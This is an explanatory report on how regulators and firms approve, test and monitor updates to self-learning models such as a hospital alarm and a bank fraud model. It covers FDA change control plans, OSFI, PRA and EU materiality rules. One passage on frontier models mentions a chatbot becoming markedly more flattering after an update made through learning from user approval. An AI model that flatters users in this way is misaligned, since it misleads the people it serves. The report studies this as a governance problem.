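Dividing the 5% equally is stricter than necessary if most updates are good or resemble one another. Feng and colleagues' method reassigns an update's share of the 5% to later updates if it passes. A maker that expects every update to be good could use the whole 5% on the first and reuse it for each next update as long as every one passes. The overall risk stays at 5% because the first bad update has to pass a 5% test before any later one is tested. But one failure uses up the 5%, and the maker then needs new test data. A good version of the alarm fails one time in five, so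 this could happen soon.

They also relax the thresholds when successive updates are similar, as updates that share training data usually are. In one of their methods, the developer describes in advance a hypothetical procedure for producing updates. The more the real updates resemble what that procedure would have produced, the easier it is for good ones to pass. In their experiments, these methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did. Developers thus have a statistical reason to settle their update procedure in advance, though each version must still pass a test.

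If the developer is told only "pass" or "fail", they don't learn from a failed update that most of the missed emergencies involved children, so they don't know what to fix. They can look for the cause in a separate set of cases, but that takes more data.

Reused test data also become outdated. Feng and colleagues assume that the test cases come from the population the model will be used on. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, last year's test patients no longer represent its current ones, and no choice of threshold will correct that. A maker that reuses test data should still replace them when the patients or their treatment change.

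### Validating the fraud model and the alarm

For the fraud model, bank-style review of the procedure makes sense, but the bank should add a numerical test before each release. It could keep one card in ten out of training and test each night's version on 100,000 payments from those cards, about 200 of them fraudulent, all old enough to have complete labels. If the model normally catches 60% of such frauds, a programming error that cut this to 30% would be obvious, and the bank could keep the previous night's version. A fall to 57% could be due to chance. The test would also miss a weakness against this week's new fraud, because its newest cases are a month old. It guards against broken versions, and the experts' periodic reviews and replays have to deal with slower decline.

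The bank would also have to decide what to measure before choosing a number. A version that catches more fraud by blocking more honest customers could pass on one measure and fail on another. A device maker has an easier task because the stated use of its product is narrow. A bank may use one fraud score to choose which cards analysts review, block payments and set spending limits, and a version that passes for one use may fail for another.

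The alarm's maker has a pass mark for each version, but someone also has to ask whether the test patients' outcomes already include the effect of the alarm. FDA staff can ask this when they review the maker's methods, and the maker's own experts can ask it earlier if they have the authority to stop a release. If the outcomes do include that effect, the maker needs evidence about what happens to flagged patients when no alarm sounds before it can rely on the test.

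The maker should evaluate every version of the alarm on suitable test data, because each version can change the outcomes that the next one learns from. Approving the procedure once and leaving the rest to automated tests would therefore be a mistake. The maker should also update the alarm no faster than it can collect the test data, which means at most about two updates a year with only one hospital's patients and a fresh test set each time.

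## When an updated model counts as a changed model

A test before each release can stop a broken version, but it can't replace a full review. Experts or regulators can't repeat a full review every night, so someone has to decide which updates need one. An update large enough to need fresh review or approval is called a material change.

The developer can judge the size of an update by what went into the training, such as new data, a new algorithm or the amount of computation. They can also look at changes in behaviour, for example by counting how many outputs differ from the old version's, or at whether people now use the model for something else. These measures often give different results. Retraining a hospital alarm on a million new records may barely change its behaviour, while a small change to the rule that turns clinicians' clicks into labels may reduce its sensitivity by a quarter.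 A bank that starts using its fraud score to set spending limits has changed the use without changing the model.

The developer also has to choose which earlier version to compare an update with. It may differ little from last night's version but a great deal from the version that experts reviewed a year ago.

### Canada lets each bank set the threshold

OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, consulted on its draft model guideline from November 2023 to March 2024. In the draft, OSFI expected firms to approve modifications to their models, and some respondents asked how they could do that for models "that are always changing". In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI answers that institutions should set internal criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, and that approval should come before a firm implements a model change. These answers are consistent if a nightly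 update below the institution's threshold needs no separate approval, though OSFI does not say this outright.

Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), a bank gives each model a risk rating and updates the rating when the model has materially changed "in substance or usage". A fall in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure can prompt a new rating. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly the bank reviews the model, and how senior its approver must be.

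The passage on review is broader and lists events that should prompt one, including changes to a model's algorithms or parameters, breaches of performance thresholds, and significant changes in data, such as a new source or an altered definition. A model's weights are parameters, so on a literal reading every nightly retraining would need a review. But the extent of the review depends on the risk rating. For a small update, a bank could reasonably treat an automated test as the review, as long as people independent of the developers designed it.

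OSFI expects banks to define criteria for material modifications as part of monitoring. These criteria should account for changes in the model's performance, use and input data, in outside software it depends on, and in whatever the model represents. Banks should also have a process for handling "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model resets its own weights.

OSFI therefore covers training, behaviour and use, but sets no numerical thresholds. For the fraud model, a bank might decide that a change is material if more than 10 of the 100 cards the model picks differ from those it picked before, if labels start coming from a new team, or if staff use the score for a new purpose. A bank is well placed to choose such criteria because it knows its own models, but it could also choose criteria that no update would ever meet. Two banks using the same supplier's model could also reach opposite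 conclusions about the same update.

Some respondents asked OSFI for a grace period to validate a supplier's update after deploying it, because they may have little control over when it arrives. OSFI declined, but a bank may still have an exceptions policy that allows limited, specific uses before validation is complete. If a supplier replaces the fraud model overnight, the bank would need to either fall back on the old version or restrict its use of the new one.

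### Britain looks at change over time

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) also expects banks to write their own criteria for materiality and to match the depth of a review to the size of the change. But it deals more directly with gradual change, asking banks to test material changes to their models, including "material changes over a period of time in dynamic models". Dynamic models adapt or recalibrate by themselves in response to new inputs.

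The Prudential Regulation Authority's draft had a separate clause on models that keep recalibrating. Some firms objected that recalculating performance tests automatically would take a lot of computing and might be impractical for some models, such as those used in algorithmic trading. *PS6/23* (2023) explains that the regulator merged the clause with the general one on model changes, but still expects firms to manage the risk that a series of immaterial recalibrations could add up to an untested material change. The regulator's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that the April 2026 amendments changed only a paragraph about implementation and left this expectation as it was.

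The PRA expects banks to compare a model before and after a change, which is simple if a bank replaces the model in one step. But if a fraud model has retrained 200 times since its last full review, the bank could compare the current version with any of 200 earlier ones. The best choice is the version the experts reviewed, because their conclusions were about that version.

The bank can't work out how much the model has changed since its review just by looking at the size of each nightly update. Suppose that, given the same day's payments, each version would pick 98 of the 100 cards the previous version would pick. After 30 nights, the current version may still agree with the reviewed one on 98 cards if the changes have largely cancelled out, or on only 40 if every update replaced two more of the original choices.

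The bank can find out how much an update changed the model by running both versions on the same day's payments and counting the differences. Doing this once a month avoids most of the computing that firms objected to. The bank needs labels only to learn which version is better. A large difference is a good reason to call the experts back, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since a model should pick different cards when fraudsters change their methods.

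### Numerical tests for capital models

The European Union has numerical tests for changes to the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. In Delegated Regulation 529/2014, the European Commission sorted changes to credit risk models by their importance. A bank needed its supervisor's approval before making a material change. It had to notify the supervisor of certain lesser changes at least two months in advance, and could report the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

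The tests use risk-weighted exposures, which are a bank's loans and other credit exposures scaled by how risky they are. A lower total means the bank needs less capital. In the regulation's original form, a change was material if it reduced the whole group's total by at least 1.5%, or the total for the exposures the model covers by at least 15%. A reduction of at least 5% in that second total required advance notice. The Commission also listed kinds of change that were material regardless of their numerical effect.

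These numerical tests measure a model's behaviour, but they only look for the change that worries supervisors most, a lower capital requirement. That focus makes sense because a bank has a financial reason to prefer a model that lowers its requirement. But a change could make the model much worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones without changing the total. The tests would miss it, and the supervisor would have to rely on the list.

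Small reductions can also add up. Three successive changes that each lower a model's total by 14% would together lower it by 36%, although none reaches 15%. The regulation dealt with deliberate evasion by prohibiting banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, but three changes made for unrelated reasons are harder to treat as one. The supervisor would at least have advance notice of each.

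### Medical devices and the effect on patients

For a device cleared through a 510(k), the FDA requires a new submission when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or when it is a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for high-risk devices with premarket approval, whose makers generally need a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. They report other changes periodically.

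The word "could" means a maker can't wait to see whether patients fare differently. The test also applies to improvements. If retraining makes the hospital alarm much better at catching emergencies, its effectiveness has changed significantly, and the maker needs a new submission unless the FDA authorised the change in advance. Under the European test for capital models, by contrast, a change that raises a bank's capital requirement can never fail the numerical part.

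One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how a change in use can matter even when measured performance stays the same. A maker retrains its intensive care alarm, hoping to improve its sensitivity. The new version has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as the old one. But the maker notices that it can also predict when a patient will become unstable, and wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The FDA would require a new submission, because the maker's authorised plan didn't include this claim or any way of testing it.

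The FDA gives no general figure for what counts as a significant effect, but it gives better advice than the bank supervisors about which versions to compare. It says a maker's plan for future changes should include tests of each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. The maker should also describe the combined effect of all the planned changes and how each affects the others. When the FDA gives an example of a permitted loss of sensitivity, it measures the loss from the original device.

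US law also requires a company that seeks a 510(k) by comparing its product with an existing device to use the version that the FDA authorised, before any changes under a plan. Otherwise a maker could hinder its competitors by constantly updating its device. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that companies have made changes to hinder competitors in the past, because it is hard to compare a product with a benchmark that keeps changing.

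But this baseline can move too. If the maker later obtains a new 510(k) for its updated device, competitors can compare their products with that version. Over many years, each device could be equivalent to the one before it, yet the latest could differ considerably from the first. The FDA at least reviews each of these devices, whereas no one outside a bank has to review any of the changes to its fraud model.

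### Thresholds for frontier models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier model developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. As in OSFI's approach, the developer sets its own threshold, but under SB 53 the public can read it.

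Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. When the original provider develops its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The EU's code of practice, published the same month for companies that choose to sign it, relies more on a model's behaviour and use than the guidelines do. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example because more training has changed what it can do.

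The amount of computation used for an update is easy to measure, but it is a poor predictor of how users will experience the update. If an outside company had retrained a large model and made it as flattering as GPT-4o became after OpenAI's April 2025 update, the retraining would probably have used far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

In their early safety frameworks, some developers used both computation and tuning time to decide when to reassess a model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective computation, a measure that accounts for better training methods, had grown fourfold in areas relevant to risk, or after six months of accumulated further tuning. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of tuning. Both companies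 have since revised these documents. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead covered incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and significant changes in how people could use a model.

A time limit suits a self-learning model because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that an update was important. But the companies wrote these frameworks mainly to detect dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons. A model can become much more flattering while its scores on tests for those capabilities barely change. If a model learns from users' approval, its developer needs a threshold for changes in how the model treats people as well as in what it can do.

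### How small losses add up

Suppose the hospital alarm catches 90% of emergencies, and its maker may release any new version whose sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's. It makes sense to permit a small loss because the new version may give far fewer false alarms, and because no test of reasonable size can prove two versions exactly equal. But after ten updates that each lose two points, the alarm catches only 70% of emergencies. If the maker has to compare every version with the original instead, sensitivity can't fall below 88%, apart from errors in the test.

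Small declines in performance can add up over successive updates, a problem that statisticians call bio-creep in drug trials. One company shows that its new drug is not much worse than the current one, the next company compares its drug with that new drug, and after several rounds patients may be taking a drug clearly worse than the original. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for software because developers can release updates quickly and easily.

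One simulation study tested several policies for approving updates automatically. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and made neither more than five points worse than the comparison version's. In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. Each update was acceptable when compared with the version just before it, but every two updates lowered both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 points.

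A developer could produce such a series unintentionally by replacing expensive measurements with cheaper ones, simplifying the model so that doctors can understand it, or fitting each version too closely to its training data. The FDA is studying a related danger by retraining models repeatedly and testing each new version on the same small dataset.

In a second simulation, the proposals improved for the first 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end:

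| Policy for approving updates | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | – | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the proposals slowly got worse, comparing them only with the latest version lowered sensitivity and specificity by about seven points each. Comparing them with the original prevented nearly all of this loss but did badly in the second simulation. Once the model had improved well beyond the original, a version much worse than the current one could still pass, and this policy approved about 42 updates on average. Comparing each proposal with every approved version resulted in about two approvals and kept most of the improvement.

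Comparing with the latest version did slightly better still in the second simulation. Feng and colleagues explain that this policy requires less evidence for each approval than comparing with every approved version. It still rejected nearly all the bad proposals, probably because both measures fell together, so a version that was worse on both showed no improvement.

The FDA's advice to compare with both the original and the latest version would therefore have helped in each simulation, but it can miss the loss of earlier improvements. Suppose an alarm improves from 79% to 89% on both measures, and then goes through the alternating losses from the first simulation. For the first 14 of these updates, every version is acceptable compared with both the previous version and the original. By then, the alarm has lost 8.75 of the ten points it had gained on each measure.

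Comparing each update with every approved version closes this gap. The FDA guidance includes an example question about how a maker will evaluate performance against "previously validated versions, including the original version". A maker should take that to mean all of them, or at least the original, the latest and the best.

### The price of a stricter comparison

More comparisons mean more chances for a good update to fail. Feng and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing a proposed update with the oldest approved version first and moving towards the newest, stopping at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so the extra comparisons don't raise its chance of approval, and each can use the same error rate.

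The policy also has to account for many proposals over time. Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. If the developer proposes one update per round and spreads this allowance evenly, each bad update has about a 1.3% chance of passing. The allowance becomes available again as old tests leave the window. Without a window, the developer would eventually use it up, and no update could pass. In another version of the policy, the developer gains more allowance by proving that a new model is better than the last proven improvement.

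This caution did little harm when each proposal was four points better than the current model on both measures. Average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% when the policy compared proposals with every approved version, 77.1% when it compared them only with the latest, and 79.0% when it approved everything.

Stricter approval lowered average sensitivity much more when a new model was simply retrained on more and more data. The model's sensitivity started at 57% and reached about 95% by the end under every policy that allowed updates. But its average over the whole period was 92.2% when every update was approved, and only 82.5% when each proposal was compared with every approved version. If nearly all updates to a young model are improvements, waiting for proof of each one keeps patients on a poor version for longer. A maker could reasonably accept weaker proof while the model is improving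 quickly and require stronger proof once it has levelled off.

These results also assume that conditions stay fairly constant. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the models' performance rose and fell over time, so a version that was worse on average sometimes looked better. The policy of comparing each update with every approved version accepted less than one update on average, but the version in use at the end had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the model that was never updated. The difference over the whole simulation was smaller, 68.7% compared with 71.2%. A fraud model faces similar conditions whenever a new kind of fraud comes and goes, so a week of good results is weak evidence that an update is a lasting improvement.

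They also assume that the developer has accurate outcomes for a representative group of patients. The hospital alarm breaks this assumption when it prompts treatment that saves patients, because those alarms then look false. A new version that would stay silent for similar patients could pass a comparison with every earlier version and still be dangerous.

None of the policies can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. A fraud model that retrains every night would go through about 730 versions between reviews. The bank would need some way to tell when to bring the experts back early, such as a monthly count of the cards that the current version picks but the last reviewed version would not.

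The bank can do this only if it still has the reviewed version in working order. OSFI expects banks to keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. For a self-learning model, the bank should keep at least the last reviewed version and the best one since, along with the software needed to run them on current payments.

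## Approving changes before they are made

A device maker must submit to the FDA again when it makes a significant change, even if it has tested the update against every earlier version. In 2024 the median 510(k) for an AI device took 151 days from submission to clearance, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). A company that retrained its hospital alarm every three months would often have two applications under review at once, and each version would reach patients about five months after submission.

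In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the company lists the changes it intends to make to a device and the tests each change must pass. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later release those changes without another application.

### The legal basis

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change is consistent with an authorised plan, the maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplement. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling for safe use, and notification if the device doesn't work as planned. FDA officials explained in a webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025), that section 515C covers all types of device, not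 only software, and that plans are optional.

The FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). The two versions seem to be the same in substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August version, and the parts, examples and page numbers it gives match those in the December version.

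The guidance is voluntary, but an authorised plan is binding. The plan becomes part of the device's authorised description, so a company that makes a significant change without following it is generally selling an unlawful product. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new authorisation too.

### What goes into a plan

The first part of a plan is the description of modifications. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software will make each change, and whether all users will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on more data to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from another brand of equipment, and improving performance for a group of patients within the original population. "Improve the alarm using clinicians' feedback" would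 probably be too vague, because nobody could say in advance what would count as success.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- **Data.** The maker explains where new cases will come from, how it will establish the true answer for each, and how it will keep test cases apart from training. Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. The FDA also wants to know how newer records will replace older ones as patients and treatments change.
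- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain number of new cases.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker sets the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. It also checks that features it didn't mean to change haven't become worse.
- **Update procedures.** The maker explains how it will install the update, revise the labelling, inform users and monitor the result. One of the FDA's example questions is whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data and tell them if the new result differs in a way that matters to their care.

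The FDA recommends a table that links every planned change to its own methods. For the hospital alarm, an invented version might look like this:

| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Test before release | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | New records from 20 hospitals, reviewed by experts | All weights | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within five points of the original's | All hospitals |
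| Work with a second brand of monitor | Recordings of the same patients on both brands | Only the step that prepares the signals | Same result on both brands in at least 98% of recordings | Hospitals that use the second brand |

The table keeps a maker from justifying everything with one good result, because an alarm could pass the first test easily and still misread the second brand's signals.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker compares the original device with versions that each include only one change, and weighs the benefits against the risks, including bias. The maker also explains how the tests control those risks, how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For instance, if each of the alarm's two changes lowered sensitivity by three points, either would be acceptable alone under a five-point margin, but together they might lower it by six.

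For each update, the maker has to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but it keeps that evidence in its own records. If it later applies for another change, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The FDA therefore reviews the tests beforehand but may never see the results unless it inspects the company. The wording of the tests is very important because a weak criterion in the plan can allow many weak updates before anyone outside the company notices.

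### When an update fails its test

The FDA recommends that the protocol include a commitment that if an update fails its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the update. Releasing the failed version would break the plan, but failing a test or deciding against a planned change would not.

Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that only an "unresolvable" failure rules out release. If the maker investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again. A retest is reasonable if, for example, one hospital's equipment recorded blood pressure in the wrong units. But a company with a failed update and a release date has a motive to find such a cause. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing one test, a second attempt on fresh cases raises its overall chance of passing to almost 10%. The maker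 could reduce this risk by listing in the plan which faults justify a retest, and by leaving the decision to someone who hasn't seen the score.

### Fewer false alarms from a patient monitor

The FDA uses the example of an intensive care alarm, whose maker wants fewer false alarms without losing much sensitivity, to show how a plan works. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones here are invented.

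Suppose the original alarm catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows an update to lower that by up to five percentage points. The maker retrains the model and runs both versions on new recordings that include 1,000 emergencies. The original gives 1,500 false alarms and the new version gives 1,050, a difference too large to be chance. The new version catches 890 emergencies, or 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 91%. The whole interval is above the 85% minimum, so the update passes. The maker revises the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the update.

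With only 200 emergencies in the test, the same 89% would not be enough, because the interval would run from about 84% to 93% and the maker couldn't rule out a loss larger than the plan allows. The maker would have to keep the old version or, if the plan permits, collect more cases.

Suppose the maker notices that 300 of the 1,050 false alarms sounded for patients who became unstable within the next two hours. Under the plan these alarms are false because the patients were stable at the time, but they would be correct if the maker advertised the device as a predictor.

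The test results show why the FDA would require a new application for that claim. The maker has measured how often the alarm catches patients who are already unstable, but not how many patients who are about to become unstable get a warning, how early the warning comes, or how many patients who would have stayed stable get one. No one has established what staff should do for a patient who still looks well. Early treatment could save some patients and expose others to unnecessary side effects. It would also affect later training data, because when staff saved a patient after an early warning, the warning would look false.

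The maker could probably still release the new version for its original purpose, because the version met both of the plan's criteria, but the maker couldn't sell it as a device that predicts emergencies.

### A different reference standard for ventilator settings

Another of the FDA's examples concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lets the maker retrain the software for patients with a particular condition and install the new version only at the hospitals concerned. The FDA would require a new submission if the maker made this planned change but had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

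An acceptance criterion means little unless it specifies the standard that the software is compared with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the plan requires the software to come within 10% of the air volume chosen by a panel of specialists in at least 90% of cases, but it does so in only 80%. The maker can't assemble the panel, so it uses the treating clinician's choice instead. Clinicians accept the software's recommendation without question in 60% of cases, which all count as matches. In the other 40%, the software comes within 10% of the clinician's own choice 80% of the time. The software therefore passes with a score of 60% + 0.4 × 80%, or 92%.

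The rule matters most for a self-learning device, because users' reactions are cheaper to collect than an expert panel's labels. A maker that runs short of expert labels can't quietly use clicks instead. The rule also applies to improvements, such as replacing the panel with a more accurate measurement. A maker that expects difficulty could include a second standard in the plan, with its own threshold, and let the FDA judge both.

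In most of the FDA's other examples, a new submission is necessary because the change is outside the plan:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with thermal cameras, or by patients themselves |
| Software that helps take ultrasound images of shoulders | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a particular group of children |
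| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of air around a collapsed lung |

The children's case shows how narrow a plan can be. The device was already authorised for children, and retraining had improved its performance, but the maker's plan did not include claiming an improvement for that group.

### Updates that no one signs off

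The FDA will consider plans in which software updates automatically. It considers these plans more complex and says its decision will depend on the device's benefits and risks, the proposed changes and its experience with such plans. It suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what automatic updates can do and discuss their proposals with the agency before applying.

The FDA doesn't specify what the boundaries should limit. Limits on the software's behaviour are safer than a cap on how far its weights can move. A cap would be easy to enforce but could be falsely reassuring, because even a tiny change in the weights can silence the alarm for patients near its threshold. A plan that limits behaviour could, for example, let the software adjust one hospital's threshold between 35% and 45%, but only if the new setting would have caught nearly all the emergencies in a recent set of reviewed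 cases.

Someone still has to review those cases. If experts must read patients' records to establish who was unstable, installing the update automatically saves only the last and shortest step. A hospital with 50 emergencies a month would need 20 months to collect the 1,000 emergencies in the patient monitor example. Automatic updates could come much faster if the software treated clinicians' responses as correct, but then the test would contain the same errors as the training data.

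Local updates make the shortage of test cases worse, because each hospital's version needs its own test. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain which local conditions justify a different version and to keep each site's labelling accurate for the version it uses.

In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were locked. No authorised device is publicly known to have started learning continuously since then, though the public summaries contain too little detail to rule it out. The FDA's policy on automatic updates is therefore largely untested. For now, a PCCP is mainly a way to replace one locked model with another more quickly.

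### Why so few devices have a plan

In a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of these plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four elements appeared for 72%. An element missing from a public summary may still be in the plan, since companies can withhold trade secrets.

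Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found plans for 22 radiology devices cleared in 2025. Together, that is 50 devices, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years across all fields. The researchers may have used different definitions, but part of the disagreement comes from the FDA's records. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the FDA's database didn't match the device's own summary. Even on the highest count, five in six devices had no plan.

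Timing explains some of this. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, and makers would have designed many of the 794 devices and applied to sell them before then. About two-thirds of the radiology plans found up to April 2026 came in 2025, which fits this explanation. If timing is the main reason, the share should rise noticeably over the next few years.

Inexperience seems less important. Dabek and colleagues concluded that companies with different levels of experience could generally get a plan authorised, and attributed the low numbers to "unidentified barriers". The study of 2024 devices suggests that makers are unsure how to manage a changing model under the FDA's new expectations, but it didn't survey any makers.

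Some of the barriers may be procedural. A maker can't establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter route for certain changes to its own device. Baumhardt calls this unfortunate. But only 20 of the 159 AI devices cleared through a 510(k) in 2024 used that route, so this restriction can't account for most of the missing plans. The FDA may also refuse a plan if the company has a poor record of following quality system rules. And because the FDA must be satisfied with every change in the plan, including one can delay the device's authorisation. If problems with the plan remain, the FDA may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan, and a company anxious to start selling may well do so.

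The most convincing explanation for the small number of plans, though nobody has tested it, is that a plan isn't worth the trouble for most makers. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. A company that makes one such change every two years would avoid one wait of about five months, but it would have to specify the change, its data and its tests before knowing what users will complain about. A plan is nearly essential for a company that wants to retrain every month, so the small number of plans may mean that few device makers yet want to update their models often.

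The FDA recently refused a 510(k) exemption for software that helps radiologists detect disease. An exemption would also have let makers avoid repeated submissions. Without one, a plan is the main option for makers who want to update such products quickly.

### Planned changes in Europe, Canada and Britain

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. Providers of high-risk AI systems must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting a system on the market. They must repeat it after a substantial modification, meaning a change they didn't plan in the first assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in use are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

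These rules don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Medical device makers will also have to follow the device rules, which have their own requirements for significant changes.

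The European exemption suits continuous learning better than the FDA's policy does, but it can involve much less outside scrutiny. A company that sells a credit scoring model generally carries out its own conformity assessment, so it can decide for itself whether its planned changes are acceptable. A bank's fraud model wouldn't need an assessment, because the Act doesn't classify systems for detecting financial fraud as high-risk.

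The Act is more demanding about feedback loops. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a lender would have to address the loop created when its model rejects a group of applicants and then learns only from the people it accepted. The FDA's example questions cover bias in new data and in retraining, but none is specifically about a model's effect on its own training data.

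Canada's policy is similar to the American one. Health Canada lets makers of machine learning devices include a PCCP in a licence application, and they can then make the authorised changes without applying to amend the licence. Health Canada, the FDA and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles for these plans in 2023. Under the principles, plans should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users. The principles don't exempt anyone from existing rules. Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices* describes a move towards global alignment, and the MHRA has planned to include PCCPs in new British regulations.

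More countries may adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how regulators can adopt them and what a maker's plan should contain, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. A plan that works in several countries would appeal more to a company that sells one model worldwide, because the company might otherwise have to keep a different version for each regulator.

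It is less clear how plans would work for generative AI. An update that makes a medical chatbot more reassuring could also change what it tells patients about drugs, emergencies and when to see a doctor. Such effects are hard to reduce to a short list of testable changes. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to gather views on how to assess and monitor generative devices. In October, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to these products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

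### What a bank can do instead

Banks have no direct equivalent of a PCCP, mostly because they seldom need permission to change a model. In the EU, supervisors approve material changes to capital models, but the rules provide for approving particular changes, not a series of future ones.

The closest equivalent is a bank's own policy on model changes. Experts inside the bank could approve a retraining procedure with limits and tests, then allow each night's version to go into use if it stays within the limits and passes the tests.

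For the fraud model, the policy could permit nightly retraining with the same inputs, algorithm and sources of labels. Before each release, the bank would test the new version on about 200 known frauds from cards it keeps out of training. If the model normally catches 60% of them, the bank could require the new version to catch at least 50%. A version that still catches 60% on average would fail by chance on fewer than one night in 500. After a failure, the bank would record the result and keep the previous night's version. The bank would go back to the experts before using labels from a new team or using the score to set spending limits.

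Such a policy would give an examiner something definite to check. A bank that has run the test for a year can list every version that failed and what happened next, which is more informative than a statement that it monitors its models carefully. The policy would also let the bank's validators focus on the procedure and the failures.

But the bank can change its policy at any time. If the model starts failing because fraudsters have changed their methods, managers could lower the requirement from 50% to 40% so that releases can continue. They may have a good reason, since the old version may be doing even worse. The bank's validators can object if they have the standing to be heard, but no one outside the bank has to agree. A device maker would generally have to ask the FDA before lowering its requirement.

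## Monitoring a model after each update

An update can meet every criterion in its plan and still perform badly in use, perhaps because a hospital's patients differ from the test patients or because staff respond unexpectedly to the new alarms. Someone has to monitor results after release to catch such problems, and with a self-learning model they have to catch them before the next update replaces the faulty version.

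### What supervisors expect of banks

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies describe ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected, given possible changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, market conditions or the relevance of its data. Most of these changes originate outside the model, so a bank that checked only for them would be looking for data drift and could miss feedback drift.

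A model that no longer performs as expected may need an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy. An overlay is a correction that people apply to a model's output. For example, if fraudsters start buying gift cards, the bank could send every large gift card payment to its analysts, whatever the model's score. This takes effect the same day, but it also changes which payments the analysts label, and so what the next version learns. The bank should mark the labels that came from the overlay so that its developers can tell them apart.

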